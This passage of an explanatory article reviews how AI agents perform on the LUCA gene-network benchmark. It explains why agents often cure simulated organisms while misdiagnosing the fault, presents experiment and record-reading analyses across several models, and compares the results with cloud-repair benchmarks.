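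An agent that sees this might conclude that B is stuck high. Assume that an experimenter's change overrides a lock, as LUCA's instructions imply. The trait would then have these values under each explanation:

| Experiment | If A is stuck low (true) | If B is stuck high (false) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Halve B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raise B to the maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Block A | 1 | 1 |
| Raise A to the maximum | 0 | 1 |

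Only the last experiment separates the two explanations. An agent that blocked each gene once would see a large effect from B and none from A, and might dismiss A.

In a published session, Opus made the same kind of error. It blocked genes in groups of five, found two groups that affected the abnormal trait, and then tested single genes. After 21 experiments it diagnosed G012 as stuck high. Blocking G012 restored every trait, but the real fault was that G018 was stuck low.

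### Looking for the missing step

Experimenting too little may not explain why agents miss the fault. Models that ran more experiments tended to diagnose better, but Gogleva and colleagues found no such pattern among sessions of the same model. Sessions with more experiments than their model's median had a diagnosis rate of 26%, against 29% for those with fewer.

Extra experiments may still help. An agent may run more of them because an organism is confusing, so the hardest organisms would get the most experiments. In Causal Discovery Bench, exact answers became much more common when the experimenters themselves raised the budget. Varying LUCA's budget at random would show whether extra experiments help there too.

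Another possibility is that the available experiments can't identify the fault. To check this, the team simulated every possible fault in 60 organisms across three levels of difficulty. For each fault that could explain the original symptoms, they then simulated every permitted single experiment. An experiment is *discriminating* if two possible faults would give values that differ by more than 0.10 on at least one trait. Raising A in the small network is an example.

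In 14 organisms, only the true fault fitted the symptoms from the start. In another 39, the agent could rule out every rival fault by experiment. The fault is therefore identifiable in 53 organisms. In the remaining seven, some rival fits equally well whatever the agent does.

Agents diagnosed the 14 unambiguous organisms correctly about as often as the 39 others (31% against 30%), so rival explanations alone don't account for the errors. But an organism is unambiguous only to someone who knows its network. The agents had to learn the network from the same experiments, and the *LUCA* paper accepts that several networks can fit the same results. So 53 is an upper limit on what an agent could diagnose with certainty.

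For 43 organisms, experiments could rule out at least one rival explanation. Agents ran such an experiment before giving their diagnosis in 91% of sessions with these organisms. Only 30% of the sessions that included one ended in the right diagnosis. Agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after the first such experiment, so they had time to follow it up.

Of the experiments the agents chose, 24.1% were discriminating, against 19.2% for random choice. Even at the random rate, an agent choosing 15 experiments would nearly always include a discriminating one, so the 91% doesn't mean the agents chose well.

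It also doesn't mean the agents had proof that their final answer was wrong, because an experiment counts if it separates the true fault from any rival, even one the agent never considered. In one session that Gogleva and colleagues describe, the agent tested G008 in three ways, and each result was closer to the value expected from the true fault. The agent still diagnosed G008, and then cured the organism. But none of its earlier single-gene tests separated the two faults by more than 0.10. It got a decisive result only after submitting its answer, when a trait measured 0.60 instead of the 0.79 its diagnosis implied.

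Agents also neglect evidence when the material is more familiar. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents on data-analysis tasks and found that their answers often didn't change when the evidence did. Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but 41% on accuracy grounded in the evidence. Agents responded more to reversed evidence when the gene names were hidden, which suggests that they had been relying on prior knowledge. Because LUCA uses invented names, prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the agents' misdiagnoses there.

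### Pushing the true cause both ways

Correct diagnoses were most common when the agent had pushed the faulty gene both up and down. Across 420 sessions with seven models, the results were:

| What the agent did to the true cause | Sessions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never changed it | 108 | 0% |
| Pushed it one way | 156 | 4% |
| Pushed it both ways | 156 | 71% |

The two-gene network suggests why this could help. Blocking A does nothing, which could mean that A is already at its lowest level or that it doesn't affect the trait. Raising A changes the trait, so A does affect it. Together, the two results suggest that A is stuck low, but the same reasoning would suggest that B is stuck high. The agent also has to notice that raising A could not have changed the trait if B were locked.

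Gogleva and colleagues caution that causation may run the other way, since an agent that already suspects the right gene is more likely to test it thoroughly. Their figures for Opus support this reading. Opus pushed about a fifth of its targets in both directions, but did so with the true cause in 38 of 60 sessions, so it was evidently singling that cause out.

GPT-5.1 fits this account less well. It pushed the true cause in both directions in 15 of 60 sessions, roughly its usual rate for any target. It was right in 53% of those sessions, compared with 3% of the sessions in which it pushed the cause in only one direction. This is some evidence that the two-way test itself helps, though 15 sessions is a small sample. A better experiment would tell randomly chosen agents to test their main suspects in both directions.

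Agents can switch signals on but not off, which complicates the comparison for the eight organisms that had a signal permanently on. According to *LUCA*, agents ran the most useful test in 36 of the 56 sessions with these organisms. They switched on the suspected signal, which should change nothing if it is already on. Only one of the 56 sessions earned any credit for its diagnosis, and it earned half a point.

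These cases don't explain the main result. If I leave those 36 sessions out of the one-way group, its accuracy rises only from 4% to about 6%. The cases may show how hard it is to learn from an experiment in which nothing happens, since a signal with no visible effect would give the same result.

### Reading the same records with more or less help

To find out where the reasoning fails, Gogleva and colleagues cut off records of real sessions just before the diagnosis and gave them to all seven models. Each model had to make the diagnosis from the record, which typically lists 22 experiments. It couldn't run more experiments, unlike a model in a run restarted from a saved state.

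Each of the 43 organisms with a rival that experiments could eliminate had one record, and nearly all the records came from Opus. The team varied how much help the models received. The first row below comes from a simpler test with 69 separate results, and the last row gives the models' scores in their own investigations of the 43 organisms.

| What the model receives | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
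|---|---|
| One discriminating result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
| Full record, two possible faults and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| Full record only | 37–77% |
| Its own investigation | 9–58% |

Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to work out for themselves what results to expect from each fault. Every model did worse, and the same happened with records from Qwen. Finding the relevant experiment in a long record was evidently not the main obstacle.

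The drop is more serious than it looks because the third row offers a choice between two faults, so guessing would score about 50%. Three of the seven models scored between 51% and 56%. The near-perfect scores in the second row don't show that the models understand how the genes interact, because a model given the predictions can succeed just by checking which column of numbers is closer to the results.

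In 43 separate items, the two predictions were too close for the result to support one over the other. The models recognised this only 30% to 53% of the time, and otherwise usually picked the prediction nearer to the result.

Gogleva and colleagues suggest that the agents lack a causal model of the organism from which to derive the predictions. Other results from the live sessions fit this explanation. Agents also had to predict the organism's traits after two simultaneous gene changes that they had not tried together. At medium difficulty, Sonnet predicted 92% of these values to within 0.10, although it diagnosed only 35% of the organisms. An agent can use the results it has already collected from an organism as a good guide to how that organism will respond, but to predict the response if a different gene were broken, it has to know how the genes are connected.

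A model may not be able to recover that much from the record. Twenty-two experiments with three traits each give 66 numbers, but a network of medium difficulty has 58 to 75 links of unknown strength, plus other unknowns. The models also had at most 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for each answer, which leaves little room to work through a network by hand.

Qwen's results, however, suggest that the records usually contained enough to find the fault. From the record alone, Qwen named exactly the right fault in 77% of cases, more than Opus did in its own investigations. Yet when the team gave Qwen two faults to choose from, it was right only 53% of the time, though this should be easier than picking one out of dozens. The shorter list may have led Qwen to reason differently and less well, so the 51–74% range does not measure only whether models can derive predictions.

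The last two rows of the table separate errors in experimenting from errors in interpreting the records. GPT-4o diagnosed 9% of these organisms when it worked alone but 37% from the supplied records, so its own experiments were a large part of its problem. Opus scored 58% either way, as expected, because nearly all the supplied records were its own.

### When a cure is enough and when it fails

Someone with a sick organism may not care whether the diagnosis is right, as long as the treatment keeps the organism's traits healthy and conditions stay the same. The finding is a problem mainly for people who would take the cure as evidence that the agent understands the organism, or who want to use the agent's explanation elsewhere.

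LUCA's organisms are much simpler than real ones, and Gogleva and colleagues make no claim about how often such errors occur in real biology. The models tested are also well behind the newest ones. GPT-6 Astra might do better on LUCA, since it designed good experiments unprompted in Causal Discovery Bench and named the right causes every time. But in that benchmark it had to find the causes of one outcome, whereas a LUCA agent has to find a fault whose effects other genes can also produce.

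A more practical test also scores diagnosis and repair separately. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents repair failures in a running cloud computing system, and they too submit a diagnosis before the repair. Depending on the agent and model, success rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% for diagnosis and from 40.4% to 78.5% for repair. These ranges are much closer together than in LUCA, though they don't show how often an agent repaired a failure it had misdiagnosed. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that mistake a conspicuous downstream symptom, such as error messages from a website's front end, for the cause, which is much like blaming gene B for an effect of gene A.

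In the two-gene network, several later changes would undo the cure. Suppose the treatment keeps halving B's activity while A is stuck at 0:

- If something later stops the halving of B, B returns to 1 and so does the trait, because nobody has repaired A.
- If A recovers to its normal 0.5, B would be 0.5 without treatment. The treatment halves it to 0.25, and the trait becomes too low.
- If a healthy organism relies on a signal that raises A to switch the trait off, the treated organism can't respond. A stays at 0 and the trait stays at 0.5.

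An agent with the right diagnosis could predict all three. An agent that blamed B would expect A's recovery to make no difference, because it believes B is stuck whatever A does. LUCA scores a cure under unchanged conditions, where the two agents look equally good. To tell them apart, a tester could ask each agent, after a successful cure, what would happen to the trait if A returned to normal, and then run the simulator to check.
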